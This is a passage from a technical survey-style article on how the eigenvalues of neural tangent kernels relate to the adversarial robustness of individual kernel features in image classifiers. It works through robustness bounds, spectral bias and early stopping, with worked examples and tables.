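is a sum of terms that all have the same sign, and so it predicts the same class for every image, whether or not an attacker has changed it. With equal numbers of cars and aeroplanes, its accuracy and its robust accuracy are both 50%. On these plots it would rank among the most robust features, although it has learned nothing about the labels. Evidence for the link between eigenvalues and robustness should therefore come from features that are clearly more accurate than guessing.

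Both axes of the MNIST plots stop at 30%, because a single kernel feature can predict at most two of the ten classes. Guessing gives 10%. Several features together are far more accurate. In *NeuralEF*, Deng, Shi and Zhu (2022) trained a logistic regression on the values of a kernel's ten leading eigenfunctions at each MNIST image. It reached a test accuracy of 77.55% with a Gaussian kernel and 84.98% with a kernel derived from random convolutional networks. Neither is a tangent kernel, but the gap between single features and small groups should be similar for tangent kernels.

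### What the features look like

A scatter plot does not show which patterns in an image a feature responds to, so Tsilivis and Kempe computed the gradient of each feature with respect to the pixels, ∇ₓf⁽ⁱ⁾(x), and displayed it as an image. A slight increase in a pixel raises the feature's output most where the gradient has a large positive value. The gradient is also, up to sign and scale, the perturbation that a one-step ℓ2 attack on the feature would add.

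For one photograph of a car, the gradients of the first five features look fairly similar under all seven kernels, and some have a plausible interpretation. The fourth feature seems to represent the dominant colour of the image, and the fifth seems to respond to horizontal edges. Colour could well help on this task, since many aeroplanes appear against a blue sky. It would then be a robust feature in the formal sense, even though it has little to do with what makes something an aeroplane.

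The useful, non-robust features look like noise. Pictures of their gradients show no object, outline or patch of colour. Tsilivis and Kempe display examples from earlier and later in the eigenvalue order, and lecture notes they wrote with Cagnetta and others reproduce such pictures as features that predict the class very accurately. This fits the wrong-label experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which networks learned from perturbations that people could not interpret. Although these features look random, a function that classifies held-out images better than chance has picked up a regularity in the data, even if it consists of fine differences between pixels that no one can see.

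### Polynomials in the principal components

The labels given to the fourth and fifth features are interpretations of pictures. More recent work gives an approximate formula for the functions themselves. Its building blocks are the principal components of the data, which are fixed patterns u₁, u₂, … at right angles to each other, ordered by how much the images vary along them. Let γᵢ be the variance along uᵢ. After subtracting the mean image, write

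zᵢ = uᵢᵀx / √γᵢ

for the amount of pattern i in image x, rescaled to have variance one.

Karkada, Turnbull and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting kernel regression learning curves from only raw data statistics*, study the eigenfunctions of a kernel, the functions that gᵢ approaches, up to scale, as the training set grows. They consider rotation-invariant kernels, whose value depends only on the lengths of the two images and their inner product. The tangent kernels of infinitely wide fully connected networks belong to this class. For such kernels, they propose that each eigenfunction is approximately a product of Hermite polynomials in the zᵢ. The first three of these polynomials are 1, z and (z² − 1)/√2. The eigenvalue is approximately

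λ = c_ℓ · γ₁^α₁ · γ₂^α₂ · …,

where αᵢ is the degree of the polynomial in zᵢ, ℓ is the sum of these degrees, and c_ℓ is a number that depends on the kernel.

As an illustration, take three components with variances 0.1, 0.05 and 0.004, and set every c_ℓ to 1. The first six eigenfunctions are then:

| Eigenfunction | Eigenvalue | Its gradient, viewed as an image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Blank |
| z₁ | 0.1 | Pattern u₁, identical for every photograph |
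| z₂ | 0.05 | Pattern u₂, identical for every photograph |
| (z₁² − 1)/√2 | 0.01 | Pattern u₁, with a strength and sign that depend on the photograph |
| z₁z₂ | 0.005 | A mixture of u₁ and u₂ that depends on the photograph |
| z₃ | 0.004 | Pattern u₃, identical for every photograph |

A feature can therefore have a small eigenvalue because it follows a pattern along which the images hardly vary, or because it multiplies several patterns together.

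If the formula holds, it accounts for much of what Tsilivis and Kempe saw. The leading principal components of small photographs are typically smooth patterns, such as overall brightness, broad colour, or a contrast between the top and bottom halves. Gradients built from them would look like a dominant colour or a horizontal edge. Components with little variance usually consist of fine detail. A product of several components has a gradient that mixes their patterns in proportions that change from image to image. Gradients of either kind could easily look random. The low-variance components also respond steeply to small changes, which suggests why they would be fragile.

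The formula also makes the similarity between architectures less surprising. The kernel affects only the numbers c_ℓ, so it can reorder the eigenfunctions but not change them. Five of the seven kernels that Tsilivis and Kempe tested come from fully connected networks, and in this account they share approximately the same eigenfunctions. Their agreement then follows from using the same images and should not count as five separate confirmations. The two convolutional kernels are more informative. They treat neighbouring pixels differently from distant ones, so they are not rotation-invariant, and the formula does not explain why their features look similar.

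Karkada and colleagues prove the formula for Gaussian data in two limiting cases, and for real images they treat it as a hypothesis to test. In one test, the eigenvalues and eigenfunctions of a shallow ReLU network's tangent kernel matched the predictions well on ImageNet-32, a collection of photographs shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Before this test, the researchers had partly evened out the variances of the components and scaled every image to the same length. These steps matter because the formula treats the images as if they lay on a sphere, which is reasonable when the effective dimension, (Σᵢγᵢ)²/Σᵢγᵢ², is high. It was about 40 for the processed ImageNet-32 images but only about 9 for unprocessed images from CIFAR-5m, a large synthetic imitation of CIFAR-10. The ReLU tangent kernel was particularly sensitive to a low effective dimension. Even with a smooth Gaussian kernel, the agreement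 is worse for MNIST than for CIFAR-10 because the digits' principal components are further from Gaussian.

The formula is therefore a good qualitative guide to the car and aeroplane features but a weaker one for the digits. Karkada and colleagues compare eigenfunctions only in groups with similar eigenvalues, so their results cannot confirm that an individual feature, such as the fifth, is a particular polynomial. Their experiments also test predictions about eigenfunctions and test error, not robustness, so the link to robustness is an inference. One could check it by measuring how much of each feature's gradient lies along the leading principal components of the car and aeroplane images.

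Other work also ties the leading eigenvectors to the structure of the inputs. For a two-layer network, *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) relates the first eigenvector of the tangent kernel's Gram matrix to the first eigenvector of XXᵀ, the matrix of inner products between the training inputs. Lim and colleagues find that large eigenvalues can reflect only which cluster of images is largest. None of these results involves the labels, so a large eigenvalue does not make a feature useful.

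### How far the measurements reach

A single FGSM step can miss a successful attack even on a very simple feature. Suppose a feature multiplies two coordinates, both equal to 0.5, and the attack can change each coordinate by up to ε = 0.6. FGSM lowers both to −0.1, so their product stays positive and the attack fails. Lowering only one of them would have made the product negative. Some of the features that count as robust may therefore be less robust than they appear. The non-robust label is more reliable, because a stronger attack would also defeat any feature that FGSM defeats.

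The error is probably small for the leading features. If they are close to linear in the pixels, as the polynomial formula suggests, FGSM is already close to the strongest possible ℓ∞ attack on them. A related experiment also gives some indirect evidence. Tsilivis and Kempe kept only selected features and attacked the resulting predictors with perturbations computed from the full kernel, and one FGSM step and ten PGD steps gave overlapping accuracy curves. They did not attack features individually, so a PGD test of each feature would be more convincing.

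The plots also cover only the first 100 features. With 10,000 training images there are 10,000 features, so the plots show 1% of them (0.2% if the MNIST sample had 50,000 images). The observation that robust features have large eigenvalues therefore compares features only within that top 1%. Pictures of a few later features are consistent with this, but they do not show how accuracy and robustness are distributed over the other 9,900. The plots also do not show each feature's weight in the full prediction, so a large group of fragile features could account for most of the labels or for very little.

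Coloured boxes in the plots mark regions of useful and robust features. Tsilivis and Kempe call these boxes arbitrary, so counting the features inside one would not measure anything meaningful. A rank correlation between eigenvalue and robust accuracy would test the claim without such boundaries. Calculating it only for features that beat guessing would exclude constant features.

Both tasks are easy by current standards, and the kernels belong to shallow networks. Tsilivis and Kempe limited the visualisations to fairly simple models because derivatives of the kernel take a lot of computation. Ordinary networks are deeper, and training changes their kernels. Deng and colleagues trained a ResNet-20, a 20-layer convolutional network, on the same two CIFAR-10 classes, cars and aeroplanes, and approximated the ten leading eigenfunctions of its empirical tangent kernel. They grouped the test images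 by their values on these ten functions, without using the labels at this stage. The groups matched the true classes with 97.5% accuracy, compared with 67.8% when they grouped the images by raw pixels. Single features of the fixed kernels reach about 80% at best. Ten functions together do better than one, but the trained kernel has also adapted to the labels, which a fixed kernel cannot do. The robustness of features measured in fixed kernels may therefore not carry over to the features of a trained network.

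## Why are large-eigenvalue features more robust?

Tsilivis and Kempe observe that features with larger eigenvalues tend to be more robust. The formula for a kernel feature partly explains this, because it divides by λᵢ and so magnifies small differences between kernel values when λᵢ is small. From this we can derive a minimum distance that an attacker must move an input to reverse a feature, and that distance is shorter for features with smaller eigenvalues.

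### The norm of a kernel feature

A kernel is an inner product in another representation of the inputs: Θ(x, x′) = Φ(x)ᵀΦ(x′), where the feature map Φ turns each input into a long vector. For a finite network, Φ(x) is the gradient of the output with respect to the parameters. Functions in the kernel's function space have the form f(x) = wᵀΦ(x), and the norm ‖f‖ is the length of the shortest such w. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

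|f(x + δ) − f(x)| ≤ ‖f‖ · ‖Φ(x + δ) − Φ(x)‖.

The first factor depends only on the function, and the second only on the kernel and the perturbation.

For the i-th kernel feature, w is (vᵢᵀY/λᵢ) Σⱼ (vᵢ)ⱼ Φ(xⱼ). The sum in this expression has squared length vᵢᵀΘ(X, X)vᵢ = λᵢ, which gives

‖f⁽ⁱ⁾‖² = (vᵢᵀY)²/λᵢ.

At the training image xⱼ the feature's output is (vᵢᵀY)(vᵢ)ⱼ, and its sign cannot flip unless the output changes by at least that much. Dividing this output by the norm cancels the label factor, so a flip requires

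‖Φ(xⱼ + δ) − Φ(xⱼ)‖ ≥ √λᵢ · |(vᵢ)ⱼ|.

The right-hand side is the feature's threshold at xⱼ. The same condition holds at a new image x, with gᵢ(x) in place of (vᵢ)ⱼ.

For the two images with kernel value 1 with themselves and 0.9 with each other, the feature with eigenvalue 1.9 has a threshold of 0.97 at each image, and the feature with eigenvalue 0.1 has a threshold of 0.22. Φ maps the images to points √0.2 ≈ 0.45 apart. The second feature has opposite signs at these points, so it must change sign between them, and its threshold is exactly half the distance.

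Because vᵢ has length one, the squared thresholds of feature i add up to λᵢ over the training set, so their average is λᵢ/n. The eigenvalue therefore determines the feature's total robustness, and the scores determine how that total is distributed across the training images. At a single image xⱼ, the squared thresholds of all n features add up to Θ(xⱼ, xⱼ), which does not depend on n. With thousands of features, most must therefore have very small thresholds at any given image.

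### How far a small perturbation moves the feature map

To turn a threshold into an angle or a number of pixels, one has to know how fast Φ moves. For some of their experiments, Tsilivis and Kempe use a two-layer ReLU network without bias terms in which only the first layer learns. For two inputs of length one at an angle α, its tangent kernel is

Θ(x, x′) = (1/2 − α/2π) cos α.

Unit length is no real restriction here. Stretching an image multiplies all its kernel values by the same positive number, which cannot change the sign of a feature, so only the angle matters. The squared distance between the two inputs under Φ is

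Θ(x, x) + Θ(x′, x′) − 2Θ(x, x′) = 1 − (1 − α/π) cos α ≈ α/π + α²/2.

For small angles, Φ therefore moves by about √(α/π). The square root comes from the ReLU units, each of which is active on one side of a plane through the origin and inactive on the other. Rotating the input by α moves it across the planes of a fraction α/π of the randomly initialised units. When a unit switches on or off, its part of the gradient changes abruptly, however small the rotation, so the squared distance that Φ moves is proportional to the number of units that switch.

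Bietti and Mairal (2019), in *On the Inductive Bias of Neural Tangent Kernels*, prove that Φ is not Lipschitz for a two-layer ReLU network in which both layers learn, meaning that the ratio of its movement to the input's movement has no upper bound. In the formula above, this ratio is about 1/√(πα), which grows without limit as α shrinks. They also prove a weaker guarantee that, for unit-length inputs, Φ moves by at most √‖x − x′‖ + 2‖x − x′‖. The square-root term comes from the first layer's gradients. If only the output layer learns, Φ moves no farther than the input. For smooth activation functions, Φ moves by at most a constant multiple of the input's movement. Deep convolutional ReLU networks have a bound with a similar square-root term and constants that grow with depth.

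Combining √(α/π) with the threshold, a small rotation cannot flip feature i at xⱼ unless

α ≥ π λᵢ (vᵢ)ⱼ², approximately.

Suppose λᵢ/n = 0.01 and |(vᵢ)ⱼ| = 1/√n, the size every score would have if all were equally large. Then the threshold is 0.1, and angles below about 0.03 radians (1.7 degrees) are safe.

If a CIFAR-10 photograph's pixels have a root-mean-square value of 0.5, an ℓ∞ attack with a budget of 8/255 can rotate it by up to about 0.063 radians, twice the safe angle. The squared movement of Φ is then about 0.022, and the norm argument protects only features whose squared thresholds exceed that. For this kernel, the squared thresholds at any one image add up to only 1/2, so the argument can protect at most 22 features there, whatever the size of the training set.

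The table shows how quickly the protection disappears. The safe angles are calculated for |(vᵢ)ⱼ| = 1/√n. The last column gives the share of training images on which the CIFAR-10 attack cannot flip the feature if the scores instead follow a normal distribution with the same mean square.

| λᵢ/n | Safe angle, ReLU kernel | Safe angle if Φ moves no farther than the input | Images protected, ReLU kernel |
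|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.235 | 0.32 | 64% |
| 0.01 | 0.030 | 0.10 | 14% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.03 | under 0.001% |

The safe angle is nearly proportional to λᵢ for the ReLU kernel, but only to √λᵢ when Φ moves no farther than the input. This suggests that the activation function and the choice of which layers to train affect how strongly robustness depends on the eigenvalue. According to Bietti and Mairal, training both layers makes Φ less smooth but lets the kernel approximate a wider range of functions.

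The argument is of little use on MNIST. The perturbation budget is 0.3, and a typical digit has a root-mean-square pixel value of about one third, so the perturbation can be almost as long as the image. Φ can then move farther than any threshold. But some MNIST features keep part of their accuracy under FGSM, so the norm alone cannot explain their robustness.

The argument is also strictly valid only for the infinite-width kernel. Bietti and Mairal point out that a finite network's function, and even its linearisation, lies outside the kernel's function space and may be less smooth. They suggest this mismatch may be a source of adversarial vulnerability.

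### Proposition 5.2 and its numerical check

Singh and colleagues set out to prove what Tsilivis and Kempe had observed. Their Proposition 5.2 states that a perturbation of bounded size changes the output of the i-th kernel feature by at most the order of 1/λᵢ. The proof assumes that the kernel's gradient with respect to the image is Lipschitz, which permits a first-order Taylor expansion:

f⁽ⁱ⁾(x + δ) − f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = λᵢ⁻¹ (δᵀ∇ₓΘ(x, X) + R) vᵢvᵢᵀY,

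where R is a remainder that the Lipschitz assumption keeps small. The proof then treats everything except λᵢ⁻¹ as a constant, and the bound follows.

The assumption excludes the two-layer ReLU kernel above, whose value falls in proportion to α in every direction around a training image, leaving a sharp peak with no gradient at the top. The proposition holds for smooth kernels, but its rate is too pessimistic because the factor ∇ₓΘ(x, X)vᵢ also depends on i. By the norm argument, Θ(x, X)vᵢ is the inner product of Φ(x) with Σⱼ (vᵢ)ⱼΦ(xⱼ), a vector with norm √λᵢ. If Φ is Lipschitz, this factor is therefore at most of order √λᵢ, and dividing by λᵢ gives a bound of order 1/√λᵢ. Reducing the eigenvalue by a factor of 100 then raises the possible sensitivity by a factor of 10, not 100.

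Singh and colleagues check their proposition on a single-layer linear network, f(x) = wᵀx/d, with d = 100 input dimensions. They draw n = 1,000 training points from a Gaussian distribution in which one coordinate has variance 1 + √(d/n) ≈ 1.32 and the others have variance 1. When they perturb the inputs by 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, the features with large eigenvalues change least.

This network is simple enough to solve exactly. Its kernel is xᵀx′/d², which has only 100 non-zero eigenvalues, one for each principal direction uᵢ of the data. If sᵢ² is the sum of the squared coordinates of the training points along uᵢ, then λᵢ = sᵢ²/d² and

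f⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = (vᵢᵀY)(uᵢᵀx)/sᵢ.

A perturbation of length Δ along uᵢ changes this output by |vᵢᵀY|Δ/sᵢ. For a fixed label factor |vᵢᵀY|, this change is proportional to 1/√λᵢ. The experiment therefore supports the direction of the claim, but the true rate is the one from the norm argument.

It also covers a narrow range of eigenvalues. With 1,000 points in 100 dimensions, random-matrix theory predicts sample variances between about 0.47 and 1.73 along the principal directions. The one enlarged variance is exactly at the threshold it must exceed to stand out from the others, so the non-zero eigenvalues differ by a factor of at most about 3.7. For equal label factors, the sensitivities differ by a factor of less than 2. The eigenvalues of real-image kernels differ by far more.

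### What the bounds leave open

Both results are upper bounds on how much a feature can change, so a feature with a small eigenvalue can be brittle but need not be. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is an equality only if the perturbation moves Φ parallel to w, the vector that defines the feature. An attacker can change Φ only by changing the pixels, which usually moves Φ in many directions at once, most of which have no effect on this feature.

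The norm argument can greatly underestimate a feature's robustness. In the earlier circle example, the feature of frequency 9 withstands shifts of up to 10 degrees at its peaks, but the argument guarantees only about 0.2 degrees there. In the linear network of Singh and colleagues, by contrast, the argument is exact because Φ(x) is x/d and the attacker can move it in any direction.

A change in a feature's output changes the predicted label only if the output's sign flips. If an attack can change two features by 0.02 each, and their outputs are 1 and 0.01, it can flip only the second. Proposition 5.2 limits the change without comparing it with the output, so it cannot by itself establish anything about robust accuracy. In the linear example, an attack can flip the output if the perturbation is longer than |uᵢᵀx|. Even at Δ = 0.1, an attack aimed at a single feature flips it at only about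 6% of the points for the largest eigenvalue and 12% for the smallest non-zero one. The features' sensitivities follow the predicted order, but all of them are stable by the standards of image classification.

Neither bound depends on the correct label of the attacked image, so both also hold for features that are constant, or stable but wrong. Singh and colleagues do use the labels in another result, Proposition 5.1, which concerns directions in a model's feature space. Directions with large eigenvalues are robust by their definition only if they align with the signal that generates the labels.

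### Low and high frequencies

A second explanation is based on the shape of the features. If the training points are spread uniformly over a sphere, the eigenvectors approach spherical harmonics, the higher-dimensional equivalents of sines and cosines. Basri and colleagues show that for a two-layer ReLU network with bias terms, the eigenvalues fall faster with the frequency k than they do on the circle, roughly as 1/k³ on the ordinary sphere. In general, the power of k in the denominator is close to the number of input coordinates.

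Low-frequency functions cannot change quickly. Along any great circle, a harmonic of frequency k is a sum of sines and cosines with frequencies of at most k. By Bernstein's inequality, its slope on the circle is at most k times its largest absolute value there. An attacker must therefore turn the input by at least 1/k radians to bring the function from a peak down to zero. High-frequency functions can change sign over much shorter distances, and they also have small eigenvalues, so the two explanations agree. Tsilivis and Kempe also associate their robust features with low frequencies, but they do not measure the frequencies of their image features.

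For photographs, frequency in this sense is too coarse to explain the observed pattern. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 pixel values. On a sphere in that many dimensions, there is one constant harmonic, 3,072 linear ones of frequency 1, and about 4.7 million of frequency 2. If the images were uniformly distributed, the linear harmonics would all have the same eigenvalue. The first 100 features would then be constant or linear, so their frequencies could not explain why some are more robust than others.

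The differences among the leading features must therefore come from the uneven distribution of real images. The polynomial formula of Karkada and colleagues suggests that they come from the variance of each pattern. To reverse the sign of a linear feature proportional to uᵢᵀx, an attacker with an ℓ2 budget has to move the image a distance of |uᵢᵀx|, which on centred data is typically about the standard deviation along uᵢ. A pattern that varies a lot between images therefore gives a feature with a large eigenvalue that is hard to reverse. The Gaussian check of Singh and colleagues demonstrates this variance effect, not a frequency effect, since all of its features are linear.

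A feature's frequency at the training points can be a misleading guide to its robustness, as the slow odd-frequency waves of the bias-free kernel showed. The norm argument avoids this mistake because those features have tiny eigenvalues and therefore large norms, which allow them to oscillate between the points.

### When the data are unevenly spread

On uneven data a single feature no longer has a single frequency. Basri, Galun and colleagues (2020), in *Frequency Bias in Neural Networks for Input of Non-Uniform Density*, solve this case for points on a circle whose density p(x) is constant within each of several regions. Under a technical condition on the density, the eigenfunctions of the two-layer kernel with bias terms satisfy

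f″(x) = −(p(x)/(πλ)) f(x),

where λ is the eigenvalue in the limit of many points, corresponding to λᵢ/n. Within each region the solution is a cosine of frequency √(p/(πλ)). The distance from a peak to the nearest sign change is a quarter of a wavelength, or

(π/2) √(πλ/p).

At a given place, a larger eigenvalue still means a lower frequency, so an attacker must move farther to reverse the feature. That distance grows as √λ, more slowly than the safe angle in the norm argument, which is nearly proportional to λ. But the distance also depends on the local density. In one of their examples, three equally long regions have densities in the ratio 1:2:4. Each eigenfunction oscillates twice as fast in the densest region as in the sparsest, so an attacker needs to move only half as far there. A feature in the densest region is therefore as easy to reverse as one with a quarter of its eigenvalue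 in the sparsest.

This affects robust accuracy, which is an average over the data. In the example, 57% of the points lie in the densest region, where every oscillating feature is least robust. The amplitude of an eigenfunction is also no larger in a dense region than in a neighbouring sparse one, which lowers the feature's thresholds in the dense region. So two features with similar eigenvalues can differ in robust accuracy if they predict correctly in different regions.

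These formulas hold only on the circle. Basri and colleagues found the same local frequencies numerically for a fully connected network of depth 10. They conjecture that in higher dimensions the eigenfunctions resemble patches of spherical harmonics, with higher frequencies where the data are denser. Their evidence comes from simulations, including one on an ordinary sphere with data 12 times denser in one half than in the other. Photographs have thousands of dimensions and no such regions of constant density, so extending the link between eigenvalue, local frequency and robustness to them is still an extrapolation.

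## Are the robust features learned first?

In the fixed-kernel regime, gradient descent fits features in order from largest eigenvalue to smallest. Features with large eigenvalues also tend to be more robust, so training should fit most robust features early and most non-robust ones late. Stopping at the right time would then give a more robust classifier than training to the end. The order by eigenvalue is exact in this regime, but the other steps of the argument depend on the labels, the noise and the type of attack.

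### How fast each feature grows

The closed form for the prediction at time t contains the matrix I − exp(−ηtΘ(X, X)). It has the same eigenvectors as the Gram matrix, with 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) in place of λᵢ, so

fₜ(x) = Σᵢ (1 − exp(−ηλᵢt)) f⁽ⁱ⁾(x).

At time t, feature i has reached the fraction 1 − exp(−ηλᵢt) of its final size on every image. It reaches 95% at t ≈ 3/(ηλᵢ). If one feature's eigenvalue is 100 times smaller than another's, it takes 100 times as long to learn and is 3% complete when the other is 95% complete. The network therefore learns features with larger eigenvalues first, an ordering known as spectral bias. In the circle example, the wave of frequency 9 takes about 180 times as long to learn as the wave of frequency 1.

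Training only rescales each feature. This changes the mixture of features in the model's output, but a feature tested alone has the same accuracy and robust accuracy throughout training.

Early stopping also limits how much the predictor magnifies small differences between kernel values. The fully trained feature has a factor of 1/λᵢ, but at time t this factor is (1 − exp(−ηλᵢt))/λᵢ, which never exceeds ηt. Summing the features' squared norms gives ‖fₜ‖² ≤ 0.41 ηtn, so by the norm argument, the bound on the change a given perturbation can cause grows only as √t.

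### An example with two features

Two features are enough to show the effect on robust accuracy. Let x₁ and x₂ be independent Gaussian coordinates with variances 1 and 0.01, and let the label be the sign of x₁ + 10x₂. Each coordinate alone predicts the label with 75% accuracy. Under an ℓ2 attack with budget 0.1, x₁ alone keeps 71% accuracy and x₂ alone only 29%. A linear predictor trained by gradient descent on unlimited data has one feature for each coordinate, with eigenvalues 1 and 0.01. With η = 1, it develops as follows:

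| Time t | Share of x₁ feature fitted | Share of x₂ feature fitted | Accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 95% | 3% | 76.0% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 100% | 10% | 78.0% | 72.2% |
| 30 | 100% | 26% | 83.1% | 70.6% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 92.9% | 58.8% |
| 300 | 100% | 95% | 99.2% | 48.9% |
| ∞ | 100% | 100% | 100% | 47.7% |

Robust accuracy rises slightly and then falls by about 24 percentage points, while ordinary accuracy keeps rising. Stopping at t = 30 keeps nearly all of the robust accuracy but gives up 17 points of ordinary accuracy. No stopping time gives both, because the brittle coordinate carries half of the information about the label.

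Robustness does not always fall as later features are learned. On the circle, the late features sharpen the prediction without moving the decision boundary, so the sum of all the features is as robust as the first feature alone.

### What happens in wide networks

Tsilivis and Kempe trained wide two-layer networks close to the fixed-kernel regime for 100,000 epochs. Robust accuracy eventually fell to 0%, both for cars and aeroplanes and for MNIST. They also displayed the loss gradient for one CIFAR-10 image after 100, 1,000 and 10,000 epochs. In both the networks and the kernel predictor, the gradient changed from a coherent pattern to something like noise. They attribute both changes to useful, robust features being fitted before useful, non-robust ones.

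The observations are consistent with this explanation, but late features that merely fit peculiarities of the training set could also make the gradient noisy and lower robust accuracy. The gradient pictures are for a single image, and Tsilivis and Kempe did not measure how much each feature contributed to the errors at each time. To separate the two causes, one could compute fₜ, remove only the late features that predict held-out labels, and repeat the attack.

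### Early features must also match the labels

The order of fitting depends on the eigenvalues alone, so a feature can come early and have nothing to do with the task. Proposition 5.1 of Singh and colleagues includes this condition. They consider a model βᵀφ(x) with fixed features φ and train its output weights by gradient descent on the squared loss, starting from zero. Let uᵢ and λᵢ be the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the average of φ(x)φ(x)ᵀ. After t steps the weights are

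b⁽ᵗ⁾ = Σᵢ (1 − (1 − ηλᵢ)ᵗ) uᵢuᵢᵀβ,

which is the discrete version of the formula above. Directions with large eigenvalues come first, but the proposition calls them robust only if they align with β, the signal that generates the labels.

Singh and colleagues score each direction by λᵢ(βᵀuᵢ)². They suggest that early stopping could replicate their defence, which keeps only the highest-scoring directions of a trained network. But the two methods can favour different directions. A direction with λ = 10 and (βᵀu)² = 0.01 scores 0.1, and one with λ = 1 and (βᵀu)² = 1 scores 1. Early stopping favours the first because its λ is larger, while the defence favours the second because its score is higher.

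The score is also an incomplete measure of robustness. It comes from a lower bound in which the attack penalty is the same for every choice of directions, so the score ranks directions by how strongly they correlate with the labels. The proposition therefore proves the order of fitting, but not that robust accuracy is higher early in training.

### Theory of stopped kernel predictors

Hou and colleagues prove a result about robustness over training time for the tangent kernels of deep ReLU networks. They consider regression, where each label is f*(x) plus random noise. The input x lies in the d-dimensional unit cube, and its density is bounded above and away from zero. The attacker may move x a Euclidean distance of up to r. The adversarial risk is the largest squared difference between the prediction at the moved point and f*(x), averaged over x.

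Suppose that f* has smoothness s > d/2, which roughly means that it has s square-integrable derivatives, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a Gaussian's. Training until t* = n^((d+1)/(2s+d)), with time scaled so that η = 1/n, then gives an adversarial risk of at most the order of

n^(−2s/(2s+d)) + r^(2 min(1, s)).

No method can achieve a better rate over all functions of that smoothness. The first term is the usual error from limited data. The second remains even with unlimited data, because f* can vary within the distance the attacker can move an input.

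If training continues to convergence, the risk is at least a constant times log(nrᵈ), provided that the noise is Gaussian, f* is bounded, and nrᵈ grows without limit. The quantity nrᵈ is roughly the number of training points within the attacker's reach. A fully trained predictor reproduces every noisy label, so the attacker can move x to the nearby training point with the largest error. The bound is logarithmic because the largest squared error among m Gaussian errors grows in proportion to log m.

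The same bound holds at any finite time beyond n^(6/d + 1). For d = 5, s = 3 and n = 1,000, ignoring constants, the good stopping time is about 43, and failure is proven only after about 4 million. The theorems don't establish how the risk changes between these times. In experiments with the exact kernel on two synthetic datasets and a medical one, Hou and colleagues found U-shaped risk curves. After its minimum, the risk rose steeply on the one-dimensional dataset and levelled off at a higher value on the other two.

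The problem may not show up in ordinary test error. Hou and colleagues also study the tangent kernel with a narrow spike added. For smooth targets, its fully trained predictor approaches f* in average squared error as the training set grows. Its adversarial risk still diverges, because it has tall, thin peaks at the noisy training points. These peaks occupy so little volume that a random test point usually misses them, but an attacker can search for them.

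These results support early stopping, but for a different reason from the one Tsilivis and Kempe give. The harmful late components here fit label noise, so they are not useful features. The condition on nrᵈ also means the results don't apply directly to photographs. With 3,072 pixel values and r = 0.5, nrᵈ is effectively zero for any realistic n, and a typical attack cannot turn one training image into another. Hou and colleagues list growing dimension and networks whose kernel changes as open problems.

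### Early stopping depends on how the attacker measures distance

Early stopping can also help without any label noise. Scetbon and Dohmatob (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, study linear regression with unlimited data. Inputs are Gaussian with covariance Σ, the true weights are w₀, and gradient descent from zero gives

w(t) = (I − exp(−tΣ)) w₀.

For Euclidean attacks, the best stopping time achieves an adversarial risk within a factor of 1.6862 of the lowest possible for any linear model. This is because stopping at time t has nearly the same effect as ridge regression, which penalises large weights, with a penalty proportional to 1/t. Training to convergence is optimal for sufficiently small attacks, but can be arbitrarily worse than the optimum for larger ones. The best stopping time depends on the attacker's budget, so choosing it requires knowing the budget or estimating the risk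 under attack.

Part of this benefit does not carry over to classification. If all directions have equal variance, every stopping time gives a multiple of w₀. Shrinking w₀ reduces the squared error under attack, and the best stopping time is then exactly optimal. But the sign of the output is the same at every stopping time, so early stopping cannot change robust accuracy.

The guarantee also fails when the attacker measures distance differently. Scetbon and Dohmatob give an example with two coordinates of equal variance, in which the attacker can move the first much farther than the second. The best predictor drops the first coordinate and keeps the second. Gradient descent fits both at the same speed, so even with the best stopping time, its risk can be arbitrarily many times the optimal risk. To remedy this, they rescale the data to match the attack, which makes gradient descent fit the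 vulnerable directions more slowly.

Under the ℓ∞ attacks common in image classification, the expected order can even reverse, with non-robust features learned first. This happens in the earlier toy problem with one strong coordinate and 10,000 weak ones, which follows a model from *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019). For a linear predictor, the direction that averages the weak coordinates has an eigenvalue of about 102, while most of the strong coordinate lies in a direction with an eigenvalue of about 0.36. Gradient descent therefore fits the non-robust average about 280 times faster, and robust accuracy under the ℓ∞ budget of 0.2 is practically zero at every stopping time. The average would be robust to ℓ2 attacks, since reversing it takes a Euclidean distance of about 10.

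### Robustness during ordinary training

In ordinary networks the kernel changes during training, so the formula for fₜ does not apply. Benz, Zhang and Kweon looked for the same order experimentally in *Batch Normalization Increases Adversarial Vulnerability and Decreases Adversarial Transferability* (2020). They built a version of CIFAR-10 in which the robust features of each image indicate one class and the non-robust features another. With batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's activations using the statistics of each batch, accuracy on the robust features peaked at around 80% within a few epochs and then dropped sharply. Accuracy on the non-robust features rose slowly and eventually overtook it.

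This is the most direct evidence outside the fixed-kernel regime that robust features are learned first, but the result depends on the architecture. Without batch normalisation, the network followed the robust cue throughout training. On a dataset whose only useful features were non-robust, that network did no better than chance, while the network with batch normalisation began to learn after about 25 epochs. Benz and colleagues also found that the input gradients of an ordinary ResNet-18 became less similar between neighbouring points as training progressed. This is consistent with growing reliance on non-robust features, though gradient similarity measures the network's local linearity, not its robust accuracy.

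Attacks that use one network to fool another provided another argument that robust features are learned first. Perturbations computed on a partly trained network often transfer better, and several researchers attributed this to the network's greater share of robust features. *Going Further* (Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon, 2023) tested this explanation by training networks on the robust and non-robust datasets of Ilyas and colleagues. If networks moved from robust to non-robust features during training, transfer should have worsened over time for the network trained on the robust dataset and improved for the other. Instead, transfer from both networks peaked at around the same epochs and then declined. The peaks came just after each cut in the learning rate, moved when the researchers moved the cut, and disappeared when the rate stayed constant. This undermines transfer as evidence that robust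 features come first, but it does not contradict the conflicting-cue experiment, which measured reliance on the two kinds of feature more directly.

The opposite order is also possible in theory. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) proves that, in a model of adversarial training on structured data, the network first partly learns non-robust features. The attack then stops their growth, and the robust features overtake them.

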